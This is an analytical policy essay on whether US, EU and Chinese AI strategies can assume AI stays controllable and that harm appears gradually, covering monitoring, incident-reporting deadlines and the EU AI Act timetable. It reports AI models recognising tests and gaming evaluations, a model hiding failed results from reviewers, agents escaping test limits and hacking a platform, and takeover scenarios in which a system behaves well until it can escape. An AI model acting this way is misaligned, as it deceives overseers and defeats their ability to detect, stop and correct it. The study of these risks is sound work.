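The plan gives a practical reason for this research programme. Unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake, and breakthroughs would let the United States use AI to its "fullest potential" there. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also ties the programme to national security uses. The plan thus presents poor control as an obstacle to using AI, while someone who feared loss of control would call it a danger in itself.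 Either view would support much of the same research.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, seems to overstate the proposal's weight in placing it "at the heart" of the plan and calling it a major investment. The proposal is one of thirty headings, and the passage gives no sum of money. Breaking Defense also points out that the plan recommends actions rather than ordering them.

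The same drafters also want a "try-first" culture for AI across American industry. They see slow adoption as the bottleneck, especially in health care, and blame it partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards. They propose "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test AI tools under a regulator's eye. The drafters admit that nobody understands the systems well, but a clinic can try an AI tool for scheduling appointments without knowing how it works, as long as the staff can drop it and go back to the old method. For this measure to work, at a minimum, operators must be able to stop the tools they try, and early failures must be small. The measure therefore depends on operator control and the gradual-harm premise, since the drafters have conceded that developer control is incomplete.

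The drafters' support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, rests on a stronger assumption. For the policy to work as intended, either no widely used open model can turn out to need recalling, or operators must be willing and able to deal with the fault themselves. An operator with its own copy has more control than one who rents access, because no supplier can withdraw it. The developer has less control, because it can't recall or correct copies that are already on other people's computers. The drafters also want American open models to become global standards, which they see as a way to increase the state's influence.

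"Control" has yet another meaning in the plan's section on international policy, where two headings concern export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The state uses these to determine who gets the hardware, and they have no effect on whether a model behaves as intended. Two more headings, on responding to AI incidents and on evaluating national security risks in frontier models, concern ways of detecting problems.

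On societal control, the US strategy treats the AI race as a fact and says America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", which leaves little room to ask how far the country should go. But an elected government made this choice, and a later one may still be able to reverse it.

### "Trustworthy" and "human-centric" in European texts

EU officials prefer other adjectives. Between 2019 and 2021, they described the AI they wanted as "trustworthy" and "human-centric". *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024) quotes many of these passages. One European Commission text from 2021 lists "human-centric, sustainable, secure, inclusive, accessible and trustworthy".

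Governments favour the terms "human-centric" and "trustworthy", but neither is a claim about control. "Human-centric" describes whom AI should serve, which doesn't tell anyone whether people can correct or stop it. "Trustworthy" comes closer, because a system that nobody could correct would hardly deserve trust. But the term also covers privacy, accuracy and respect for rights, so an official can make a system more trustworthy without making it easier to stop.

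The requirements behind the adjectives are more informative. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission wrote that developers should design high-risk systems so that "natural persons can oversee their functioning". The provider was to identify suitable oversight measures before selling the system or putting it into service. The proposal therefore makes the developer responsible for enabling operator control. Because a system that can't meet this requirement should stay off the market, the requirement depends mainly on the oversight premise.

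In ethics guidelines from 2019, an expert group advising the Commission admitted that an explanation of a model's output "is not always possible". For such "black box" systems it suggested other measures, including traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. Tracing and auditing help people find out what went wrong and fix it for next time, but they don't stop a system while it is going wrong. The suggestion is sound if people can repair the harm afterwards, so it relies on the gradual-harm premise.

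Europeans worry about foreign suppliers too. In 2021 the European Defence Agency wrote about the areas of AI most important for "Europe's strategic autonomy", a term close to what Chinese officials mean by *zizhu*. The EU texts are strongest on societal control, since they assume throughout that public authorities may set conditions on the sale and use of AI.

### The finding that governments present risks as manageable

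Schmid, Pham and Ferl examined the visions of AI that governments put forward and how these help governments and citizens feel secure. They draw on "ontological security", which means confidence in one's identity and the continuity of one's life, rather than safety from physical harm. On this view, a government that publishes an AI strategy also reassures the public, and itself, that it remains the provider of security.

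The team began with the OECD's register of AI policies and collected documents that executive bodies had published between 2015 and 2023. They narrowed these down to the most influential, checking their choices against other research. This left 31 documents, of which 11 were Chinese, 11 American and 9 from the EU. Two researchers each coded half of them, using categories for how the documents' writers imagine people and AI working together and what future they hope for. The team then discussed its impressions and the unclear cases.

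The Chinese, American and EU governments have more in common than their reputations suggest. Their officials all treat AI as a tool for meeting people's needs and as a source of military and geopolitical strength. They also present its risks as manageable, meaning that people can identify them in advance and deal with them through design requirements, tests and more research. In 2020, for example, White House officials wrote of "technical hurdles that require more R&D". The remedies differ, with Chinese authors concentrating on technical weaknesses, American authors on testing and on explaining decisions to operators, and EU authors on human oversight. The EU texts contain the most open discussion of risk.

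This is the best direct evidence that official texts tend to assume AI is controllable, but it has limits. Schmid and colleagues do not report how often two people coding the same document would have agreed. Several of their most striking Chinese quotations, including one that describes AI as a "super assistant", come from a report by a Tsinghua University institute, which may not represent the government's views. The sample also ends in 2023.

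The word "manageable" also needs careful interpretation. Officials who call a problem a hurdle that requires more research are admitting that they haven't solved it, and they may be right that they can. Schmid and colleagues warn that treating AI as a set of measurable risks makes it look controllable and leaves little room for deeper uncertainty. This is a fair criticism of how officials write, but it is not evidence that AI is unmanageable.

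The American plan of 2025 broadly fits the pattern, since it names a problem and proposes a research programme to solve it. But it is more candid than the pattern would suggest, because it says that AI will be easier to use if the breakthroughs come, without promising that they will.

### In defence of the drafters

Officials wrote most of these documents for the systems of their day. China's 2017 strategy listed speech and image recognition, industrial robots and self-driving vehicles among the technologies reaching practical use. A camera that misread faces might do serious injustice, but nobody doubted that its operator could unplug it, so a strategy did not need to argue that such systems were controllable.

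The strategies also allow for revision. The Chinese plan provides for annual assessments and for adjustments as the technology changes. The 2025 US strategy anticipates a new research plan. If Chin and colleagues are right that nobody needs control at every level, a government can reasonably tolerate some badly behaved chatbots while it keeps control of what matters more.

This defence works well for measures meant to take effect within a few years, and for the European proposal of 2021, which dealt with particular high-risk uses and would keep a system off the market if it failed. It works less well for long-range goals. The Chinese plan set targets for 2030 and called for researchers to achieve forms of combined human and machine intelligence in which learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Such systems would be very different from a camera that can be unplugged,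 so people's ability to control the cameras of 2017 was weak support for that part of the plan.

America's AI Action Plan (2025) says that developers lack sufficient control over their AI systems and proposes research to improve it. The problem is that the plan also recommends adopting AI rapidly, without waiting for the results of that research.

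## Whether the evidence supports the assumption of control

The controllability premise is easier to test once someone breaks it into steps. For people to remain able to direct, correct and stop advanced AI, four things must be true:

1. Developers can make AI systems behave as they intend.
2. When a system behaves differently, people can detect it.
3. Once people have detected the problem, they can stop or correct the system.
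4. The first three steps will still hold when AI systems are more capable and do more of AI development themselves.

Strength at one of the first three steps can make up for weakness at another. Similarly, Risto Uuk and colleagues write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims will remain controllable, but that safety measures might also control one that doesn't.

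Suppose a system departs from its developers' intentions in a fraction *f* of its tasks, and people detect a fraction *d* of these failures and correct a fraction *c* of the detected ones before they do damage. The fraction of tasks with failures that are not corrected in time is then *f* × (1 − *d* × *c*). For example, if a system fails in 100 of 100,000 tasks, and people detect 90% of the failures and correct 90% of those in time, 19 remain. Those 19 failures would be a nuisance if the system books restaurants, but could kill someone if it sets drug doses.

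The formula treats all failures as equally easy to spot. If a system misbehaves mainly when nobody is likely to notice, people will miss a larger share of the worst failures than of failures in general. The fourth step also requires that the numbers people measure on this year's systems won't get much worse in later ones.

### Instilling the behaviour developers intend

Nobody can guarantee the first step in controlling AI, which is making a model consistently act as its developers intend. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the directors of the British government's AI testing body and dated 29 November, states that there are "no known methods for ensuring" this, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. Developers get the behaviour they want most of the time, or few people would buy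 their products, but they have no way of knowing that a model will also behave as intended in the next unusual case.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, takes a similar view of the whole industry. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) reports its announcement in September 2026 that AI companies had not solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed responsibly for much longer. The admission is more credible because a company has commercial reasons to play down such problems, although a warning about a powerful product can also be good publicity.

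In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue that hard guarantees from the technology are "practically impossible" and that governments and companies should instead set rules for how people use AI. They draw on several years of building DBOT, a system that values companies' shares using agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. For example, one agent turns figures such as growth rates and profit margins into a share price, and another compares the company with its competitors.

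Rules about use suit a system like DBOT, because an investor can check its valuation before buying anything. They help less when problems start before a product has users. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development itself.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the first step requires less than people tend to think. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he criticises a central argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that an AI with motivations quite unlike a person's can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Similarly, a guide dog can lead its owner safely across a road without sharing the owner's reasons for crossing.

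The situations that matter most for control are also the hardest to study. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in going against its developers. Carlsmith's plan begins with making sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, where it could not succeed. Developers then need good reason to believe that it will behave the same way on dangerous inputs. They can't test this directly, because a realistic test would give the AI a real chance to escape control.

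### Detecting departures

People look for misbehaviour by testing models before release and by monitoring them in use. Testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could release a dangerous model without discovering the danger. In the AI Security Institute's letter, for example, Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85% of the institute's evaluation runs.

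*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, takes this worry furthest. It argues that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human constraints, and that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. If this is right, the second step fails for the most capable systems no matter how many tests people run.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The institute caught GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers, even though the model suspected a test in most runs. A model that suspects a test may take extra care, so its good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times. Suspicion does much less to weaken the evidence from bad results.

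Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it looks at real work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) explains that a monitor is meant to block an agent's action before it causes harm. Alongside ordinary security software, companies now commonly use a second language model as the monitor. It reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts), or both.

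The AI Security Institute warned in May 2026 that the foundations of this kind of oversight were likely to erode unless people intervened. Taylor and colleagues at the institute have since tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in their tests of unreleased models. Many are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

The monitors also make mistakes. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it was also shown the chain of thought. At those rates, a monitor would miss 19 or 51 of the 100 failures in the earlier example, and no one would try to correct them. The higher rate is surprising because more information should help a reviewer. Perhaps the written reasoning made bad conduct look justified, though this is a guess.

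People currently detect many AI failures, but not reliably, and detection is getting harder. It could still improve, and *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI.

### Stopping and correcting a system

The best evidence on intervention comes from accidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee on science and technology, describes the incident in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), which asks the British government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still enough.

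In August, the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had given them. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' access to the internet, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

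This is good evidence for the third step, since the institute could stop its evaluations, change the controls and start again. But it made these changes only after the agents had acted against people outside the test. Stopping a system is also of limited use if others don't learn what went wrong. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about a separate incident for many months before disclosing it.

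Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because he thinks the word misleadingly describes software as if it were a person. He has a point, since the word draws attention away from what the people did. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and some of its remedies were ordinary security measures. Even so, the agents did things their operators had not intended.

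None of these incidents was a permanent loss of control. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale on which the mildest cases are "deviations", which do limited harm and are easy to interrupt. "Bounded" loss of control does severe harm but is still fairly easy to interrupt, while "strict" loss of control does severe harm and is hard to interrupt. The institute's accident looks like a deviation. It shows that people can intervene when they run the system themselves and it puts up little resistance. It is much weaker evidence about a system that resists or is running on thousands of strangers' computers.

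### Whether control will last

The fourth step is the weakest. The first step is already false if it requires a guarantee, but that is tolerable while people catch and correct most failures. The fourth step requires them to keep doing so with systems that nobody has built or tested yet.

The AI Security Institute's letter includes figures on how much AI development now depends on AI. OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% only six months earlier. The two figures measure different things, and neither means that an AI system has designed its own successor without people.

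De Zoete and Burnikell see two trends that could reinforce each other. Highly capable AI systems could take over more of the work of developing AI, speeding it up, while people become less able to monitor those systems. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, adds that by February the institute had lowered its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete by itself from eight months to under five. If development sped up, testers would have less time with each model and would rely more on AI systems to do the checking, so a fault that one generation failed to notice could pass into the next.

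The institute's directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could on the current course advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement.

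A lack of evidence that the techniques will work is not evidence that they will fail. Much of the disagreement is about whether safety or danger has to be shown first. Engineers must show that a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it, and people who apply the same standard to advanced AI will find the letter alarming. Others think that those who want to restrict a useful technology should first show that it is dangerous, and for them "highly uncertain" is a reason to hold off on restrictions. The letter alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it.

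Past findings are a reason for caution about the future. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published a report on AI capabilities in which no model it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Greenberg, a reporter for the technology news site DIGIT. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, officials rightly explained that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. By the following August the institute was reporting an accident of its own. The tests were different, so this isn't a measured trend, but a government that had read the earlier report as lasting reassurance would have been wrong within nine months.

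The best argument on the other side is that AI can also speed up safety research. Carlsmith calls this "AI for AI safety", and he wants people to use one generation of AI to get better at making the next one safe. But the plan depends on people being able to tell good safety research from work that only looks good. If AI systems do most of the research and most of the checking, people face a harder version of the second step.

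### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

Full loss of control would take more than the misbehaviour seen so far. A system would need certain abilities and tendencies, such as deceiving people strategically, and its operators would have to give it enough access to use them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. At the time, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but they had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. The strongest systems now work coherently on long tasks, so this judgement is already somewhat out of date.

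Expert opinion varies widely. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, are near one end. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they write that they believe the default course has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. The dangers they count include misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule, as well as loss of control. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's Security Service (MI5), was more guarded in October 2025. In a speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but he thought his organisation should be preparing for AI systems that may evade human control.

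Uuk and colleagues tried to find out how good the evidence behind these views is. Their review, from October 2026, covers 19 recent studies of eight properties that researchers associate with loss of control. For each study they considered three things:

- Construct validity: did the study measure what it was supposed to measure? A model that seems to deceive people may only be repeating a pattern from its training data.
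- Content validity: did it cover the whole of the ability, or only a small part?
- External validity: would the result hold outside the laboratory?

Three of the reviewers separately rated each study on each of these criteria, and the majority rating was used. A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative. A study rated mostly "caution", the middle rating, could support a verdict no stronger than "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" for a property. A stronger verdict required mostly good ratings.

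| Property | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the broadest evidence |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree |
| Agency, self-preservation, persuasion, and pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself without help) | Speculative | Two studies that conflict |
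| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | Weakly implausible | The soundest study counts against it |

Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that there is some evidence for it but that the evidence has serious weaknesses. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They explicitly do not mean that loss of control is unlikely, so a government can't cite the review as proof that AI will stay controllable.

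Much in the review supports the view that the danger is exaggerated. No study firmly established that a model has one of these properties, and the only study that met the standard for a firm finding found evidence against situational awareness. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the evidence that models have these properties was still weak.

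The review has two limits that matter for national strategies. First, its evidence comes from systems available up to mid-2025. Its verdict on situational awareness already depended on how strictly the reviewers scored, and it looks especially fragile now that testers report that models suspect they are being tested in most runs. Second, the review covers only AI systems that actively seek power and leaves out the passive form of loss of control.

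Better studies may not fully close the gap. To show convincingly that a model would copy itself across the internet, researchers would have to let it try, which no responsible laboratory would do. The evidence for the most dangerous abilities may therefore always look weaker than the evidence for risks such as AI-assisted fraud, even if the danger is just as great. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should not demand the same standard of proof for every kind of risk.

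They advise governments to keep investing in evaluation, without dismissing the risk or taking resources away from dangers with better evidence. Governments should test how models behave rather than ask models about themselves, and should support more realistic tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting. Some of this spending would be worthwhile even if loss of control never happened, because criminals could also use a model that persuades people or copies itself.

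### Authority over a much more capable party

Some doubts about control don't depend on an AI system having bad goals. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental abilities. Scholars have not needed to examine this assumption, because it has always been true. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates can follow the results, question the governor and take the power back. A far more capable agent would understand its overseers much better than they understood it, and they might lose the ability to monitor it.

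Rost applies this to an imagined case in which people have given a superintelligent AI limited authority to govern. The arrangement has to meet six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (people can correct the AI or shut it down), freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. It has structural failures on four of them. Better institutions might fix the failures on scope and resilience, but those on legitimacy and domination are harder to fix. The AI's authority would lack legitimacy because citizens could not judge reasons they could not understand. Citizens would also be subject to domination. This tradition of political thought considers a servant unfree if his master can dismiss him on a whim, even if the master is kind. Citizens would likewise be unfree under an AI whose power they could not effectively challenge, even if it never harmed them.

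Rost also finds that safeguards which work independently in ordinary institutions begin to fail together when the gap in ability is very large, because they all rely on people's capacity for oversight.

The argument is weaker against most national strategies, which treat AI as a tool. Software that schedules hospital appointments, for example, doesn't govern anyone. The argument begins to apply when officials routinely accept a system's decisions because they can't assess them.

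People also rely on experts they don't fully understand. A patient can choose a surgeon by looking at how earlier patients fared, without being able to follow the operation. Rost discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority can earn its position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Rost replies that people must still be able to judge the results for themselves. Patients can usually judge the results of a hip replacement, but it would be much harder for people to judge the results of thirty years of an AI system's economic policy.

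Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", since leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, so people might keep an advantage where it matters. They might also use weaker AI systems that they trust to help supervise stronger ones. Rost acknowledges research in which weaker supervisors partly succeeded in overseeing stronger models.

Corrigibility is not among the four structural failures, and this is the most important detail for the controllability premise. Rost considers it an open research question whether developers can build corrigibility into a system capable of resisting them. The argument gives good reasons not to let a superintelligent AI govern, but it does not show that people would be unable to switch one off.

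### What a government can assume

A government can reasonably assume that operators can stop most of today's AI products when they run them on their own computers. That is enough to justify using these products where mistakes are small and easy to reverse. But a government can't assume that any developer can guarantee a model's behaviour, because the British government's own testers say that none can. It also shouldn't treat a good test result as conclusive, especially when the model may have recognised the test.

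The evidence doesn't justify assuming either that control will last or that it will fail for the AI systems of the 2030s. Officials can still plan if they treat the assumption of control as temporary. For example, a ministry that wants to use AI to assess benefit claims could let its approval lapse whenever the supplier replaces the model. Before renewing it, the ministry would ask independent testers how often the new model departs from its instructions, how many of those departures the monitors catch, and how many are corrected by staff in time. The ministry would not renew its approval if the monitors missed more departures than before.

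That works for a customer, who can decline to buy. A government that wanted to halt the development of a dangerous model would need legal powers that it may not have. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including the lack of a statutory power to gain access to models and of a power to stop them. Without such powers, a government that assumes advanced AI is under control is relying on companies to control it.

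## The assumption that harm will appear gradually

A government that cannot be sure of controlling future AI systems may still expect to have time to correct its mistakes. Officials who plan to watch for harm and then respond rely on the gradual-harm premise, which combines three claims:

1. People can see the harm when it begins.
2. Small harms come before large ones.
3. Institutions act before the harm is irreversible.

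Any of these can be false while the other two are true. Over ten years, doctors who rely on AI could lose the ability to diagnose patients without it, and nobody would notice until the AI failed. A system might behave well until it had the means to do enormous damage, so the first harm would also be the largest. Or a government might get plenty of small warnings and see the growing problem clearly, but argue for too long before acting.

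### The condition as an inequality

Correction is a race between the harm and the people responding to it. They win only if

time from first sign to irreversible harm > time to detect + time to report + time to decide + time to act.

Suppose an AI agent starts corrupting the records of a land registry that keeps its backups for 20 days. Staff notice after 4 days. The agent's supplier has 15 days by law to report the fault and takes all 15. The authority then needs 5 days to decide what to do and 2 days to have the agent stopped and the records restored. The total is 26 days, and the last clean backup is deleted before then. If the law allowed only 3 days for the report, the total would be 14 days and the registry would recover its records.

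The registry could switch the agent off on the fourth day without asking anybody. Legal deadlines matter more when only the company can stop the system, when the company would rather not stop it, or when other customers have the same fault and haven't noticed it.

If the first sign of harm is the irreversible harm itself, no institution can respond in time to prevent it.

### Incident reporting

Laws that require companies to report incidents depend most directly on the assumption that harm will appear gradually. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that governments need to hear about critical incidents so they can intervene before the incidents become catastrophes. The European Commission likewise wants reports to help it detect risks early and act quickly.

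The American deadlines below come from the text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The European deadlines apply to the most advanced general-purpose models and come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal.

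| Place | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours after establishing it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| California and New York | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
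| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU | A death | 10 days |
| EU | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines limit only the second term on the right of the inequality. In California, a developer that takes six months to discover an incident still has 15 days to report it. New York's wording is a little stricter, because a developer with good reason to believe an incident has occurred can't delay its report until it is certain.

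Neither American law sets a deadline for the agency that receives the report to decide or act. European authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report about a high-risk system, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

The American definitions also rely on small harms coming first. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require harm to have happened, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escapes and someone stops it before it hurts anyone, the developer does not have to report the escape on that ground alone. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally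 every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

In Europe, the shortest reporting deadline, two days, applies to disruption that is already irreversible. A report may stop the disruption from spreading or recurring, but it comes too late to prevent the initial damage.

### Monitoring, sandboxes and rules that improve with experience

Regulators who approve a product and then monitor it after release need its faults to become visible in use and a way to withdraw or repair it. Medicines regulators work like this. The approach also suits an AI system that runs on its supplier's servers, but it suits an open-weight model much less well because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

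A trial in a regulatory sandbox is informative if the harms of wide use also appear in a small, short test. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice will probably give some in the sandbox. But if trading agents cause trouble only when thousands of them react to one another, a trial with five probably won't reveal it.

Iterative regulation, in which legislators start with a modest rule and improve it as they learn, works only if conditions don't change too much between versions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also review every year whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies. Annual reviews of this kind are normal, but whether they are frequent enough depends on how fast AI is changing.

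### The EU AI Act's timetable

Legislators often bring a law into force in phases to give companies and regulators time to prepare. Until the later rules apply, legislators accept the harm those rules would have prevented, so they need that harm to be small or repairable.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply from different dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

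- 2 February 2025: bans on certain practices.
- 2 August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models, at first without fines.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules.
- 2 December 2026: further bans that legislators added in 2026.
- 2 August 2027: every member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox running.
- 2 December 2027: rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment.
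- 2 August 2028: rules for high-risk AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as toys.

The last two dates are 16 and 12 months later than those in the original Act, which were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of high-risk rules would have applied.

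One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official EU standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, so they had good reason to want the standards before they had to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

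The Commission had proposed making the length of the delay depend on readiness. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around. But under both versions, the timetable depended on how ready the rules and institutions were, not on how quickly AI systems were changing.

The postponement did not affect the rules that most directly concern loss of control. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office would enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August 2. Developers of the most advanced models must take measures against several risks, including loss of human control. The delay is therefore not evidence that the EU has put off dealing with loss of control.

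### How much can change during a legal delay

If a capability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) during a delay of *L* months. This factor depends heavily on *T*, and researchers have measured *T* for one capability that matters for recursive self-improvement.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models plan experiments in AI research. The tested model chooses the experiments and interprets the results. A second AI agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each run allows up to 40 hours of work on a single AI chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the eight tasks under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task is the standard.

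The main measure is efficiency. A model that needs half as much computing time as the expert to reach the same score has an efficiency of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Now suppose that a legislature passes a law on automated AI research that takes effect after 18 months. With a three-month doubling time, the capability would grow by 2^6, or 64-fold, before the law applied. A 16-month delay, like the longer of the two European ones, would allow it to grow about 40-fold. Other figures from the same study give very different answers:

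| What is doubling | Doubling time (months) | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency since December 2025, best estimate | 3.0 | 64-fold |
| The same, fast end of the 95% interval | 1.7 | about 1,500-fold |
| The same, slow end of the 95% interval | 5.0 | 12-fold |
| Efficiency from 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 | 2.4-fold |
| Quality of the final result, whole period | 14.6 | 2.4-fold |

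The 64-fold gain in efficiency in the last row means that a given result takes one sixty-fourth of the computing time, not that the result is 64 times better. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final results, they found steady growth with no acceleration.

There are other reasons to treat the 64-fold figure as an illustration. The fast trend is less than a year old, so projecting it over 18 months goes well beyond what anyone has observed. The tasks also had clear scores and quick feedback, unlike much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature. On the other hand, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average,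 compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so developers could probably get better results by spending more. Jaffe and Sherburn describe their projections as naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

Even a correct forecast of capability would not be enough to predict harm. Harm might stay flat until a system crossed some threshold, such as being able to break into a well-defended network, and then rise suddenly. It might also fall if defenders gained more from the new systems than attackers did. The calculation supports the narrower conclusion that officials who base a rule on this year's systems may end up applying it to very different ones.

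Officials can also use the formula in reverse to decide when to review a rule. If they think the rule will remain suitable until the capability has grown fourfold, they should review it after two doublings, which would take six months at the recent rate for efficiency or about 29 months at the rate for the quality of results. California's annual reviews would be too infrequent in the first case and more frequent than necessary in the second.

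How fast an incident unfolds matters much more for reporting deadlines than how fast capability grows, because even a capability that doubles every three months grows by only about 12% in 15 days.

### Harm that comes suddenly

Some researchers expect the worst harm to be sudden and decisive. In the best-known scenario, a system far more capable than people escapes their control and gains so much power that nobody can take it back. China's 2025 AI safety framework also mentions a sudden leap in intelligence. If such an event is possible, the second claim in the gradual-harm premise is false for the harm that matters most.

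The argument for expecting no small warnings is that a system capable of planning would have no reason to give any. If its plan could succeed only under certain conditions, it would do better to behave well until they arose, and its record up to then would look like evidence of safety.

However, a system that can wait for a good opportunity to escape control will probably have had less capable predecessors that couldn't, and people would catch their clumsy attempts. The escapes of AI agents from tests in July and August 2026 did limited damage, as we would expect if this is right, though nobody has shown that those agents wanted to escape control. Institutions will have time to learn from early failures if several years pass between the first failed attempt and the first that could succeed. But if the gap is only one model generation, they may still be investigating the first incident when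 the next system arrives.

AI systems could cause sudden harm without having hostile plans. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also considers groups of AI agents that compete for resources such as electricity or money and use them up before people can intervene. The paper warns that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people make decisions.

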